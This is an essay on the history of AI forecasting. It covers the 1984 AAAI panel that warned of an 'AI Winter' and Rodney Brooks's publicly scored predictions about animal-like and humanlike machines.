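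### The warnings of 1984

By the early 1980s AI was booming again, this time with companies and governments paying for expert systems. Few people were promising human-level AI, but some researchers recognised the pattern of high expectations and worried about what would follow.

Several of them discussed it in 1984 at a panel held during the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in Austin, Texas. Some later accounts say that Minsky was one of the speakers. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published a transcript that shows he was not. Drew McDermott, who had complained in 1976 about program parts called "UNDERSTAND", introduced five panellists:

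- Mitchell Waldrop, a writer for *Science*
- Ron Ohlander of DARPA
- Roger Schank of Yale, whose research was on language and memory
- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University
- John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed the expert system R1

Minsky comes up in the transcript only because Waldrop mentioned appearing with him at a seminar in New York State earlier that week, which may be how the confusion began. One founder of the AI Lab, McCarthy, did speak from the audience, to invite anyone who wanted to organise a workshop to contact him.

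Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's new programme of military AI would collapse, Japan would abandon its project to build intelligent computers, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then be unable to get money for anything connected with AI, and would rename their projects. He did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was very likely. He said that some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", a term modelled on "nuclear winter", the darkness and cold that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

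Schank thought the danger came from big business, and that what the public read in magazines made no difference. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. He argued that when these groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to Defense Department officials senior to those who ran ARPA's research. Funding for science would then disappear along with funding for products.

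Schank also fully retracted his forecast, which Minsky did not do in his interviews. He told the audience that ten years earlier Eugene Charniak, whose MIT thesis had shown how hard children's stories are for computers to understand, had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, and he added that he might not manage it in fifty.

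Others on the panel were less worried. John McDermott argued that people who expected too much from AI would become better informed when it disappointed them, and would not necessarily stop paying for it. But when an audience member asked for successful expert systems other than R1, he named several and admitted he did not know how much their owners used most of them. Ohlander expected government funding to continue and probably to increase. When asked about the speech programme that DARPA had cut in the 1970s, he said he had not been there at the time, but from what colleagues had told him, the agency had cut the programme to make way for newer projects and kept most of its other AI work. His second-hand account is further evidence against a general collapse of ARPA's support in those years.

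An ARPA representative had told Schank that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Schank blamed the shortage of researchers on industry, which was hiring people to build products. Minsky's complaint about money was therefore partly right. Basic research had lost people, but in 1984, at least, the cause was a boom in industry hiring rather than a lack of funds.

*Mind Games*, an article in *Processed World*, a San Francisco magazine produced by disaffected office workers, noted that the latest AI story in *Fortune*, published in August, backed away from some of that magazine's earlier claims. Later accounts say Minsky and Schank expressed doubts about expert systems in *Fortune* that year. Their exact words there are hard to trace, but both men expressed similar doubts elsewhere. Schank told the Austin panel that he did not much believe in expert systems, and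 Minsky had complained in 1982 that most computer scientists were building "large, useful, but shallow practical systems".

Drew McDermott's worst case largely came true, roughly on his schedule, though he had underestimated how likely it was. According to Haigh, DARPA gave up its main project to build a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. The Digital Equipment Corporation, which used R1, had 59 technical staff doing this work by 1989. Mentions of AI in books fell through the 1990s, and by 2010 they were less than a third as common as at their peak.

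### Brooks and his dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who became director of the AI Lab in 1997, has treated forecasting very differently. In his 2018 essay he wrote that the founders had been working towards general intelligence and had not come close, "even when they thought it was not so very far off". Around 1990 he had been involved in two groups that broke away from mainstream AI, one to study artificial life and the other to simulate how animals behave, and he wrote that neither had achieved its early goals. For example, scientists had mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of a tiny worm but still could not simulate much of what the worm does.

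Brooks told journalists in the essay that artificial general intelligence "isn't coming any time soon". Like Minsky's "sooner or later", this can't be scored, but on 1 January 2018 Brooks had already posted a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He gave some events a date by which they would happen and others a date before which they would not, and he marked a few "not in my lifetime". Three entries are about machines that resemble animals or people.

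| What the machine would be like | Brooks's date | What would prove him wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse: an AI system with a continuing existence, in which no day repeats another | No earlier than 2030 | Such a system before 2030 |
| A dog: a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful | No earlier than 2048 | Such a robot before 2048 |
| A six-year-old child: a robot with a real idea of its own existence, or of what people are | Not in his lifetime | Such a robot while he is alive |

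None of Brooks's three forecasts had come due by his scorecard of January 2026, so his record so far depends on his shorter-term ones, such as those about self-driving cars. These let readers begin to judge his accuracy without waiting until 2048, whereas Minsky's forecasts gave readers nothing to check for decades.

Brooks also avoided the ambiguity of Minsky's "within our lifetime" by specifying that he meant his own lifetime. He scored his list of predictions in public every year, which made it hard for him to forget one or remember it differently, as Minsky seems to have done by 1997.

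The method also has weaknesses. Brooks does not give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him, and he judges his own predictions. The wording "no earlier than" also protects a sceptic, because Brooks will still have been right if no one ever builds a robot like a dog.

The descriptions also leave room for argument. A language model can explain what people want and fear, often better than a six-year-old can. Someone might therefore argue that the model already has a real idea of what people are, and Brooks could reply that it only has the words. His entry requires a robot, which makes the test harder to pass, but it gives no way to tell a real idea from a good imitation.

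In his 2018 essay, Brooks wrote that AI was "not at any sudden inflection point", a judgement that has aged badly. He described deep learning as thirty-year-old networks with more layers and more computing power, which was broadly fair, but he underestimated what could come of it. Within about five years, millions of people were using language models based on such networks to hold conversations and write programs. The mouse entry will be the first of the three to be settled, by 1 January 2030.
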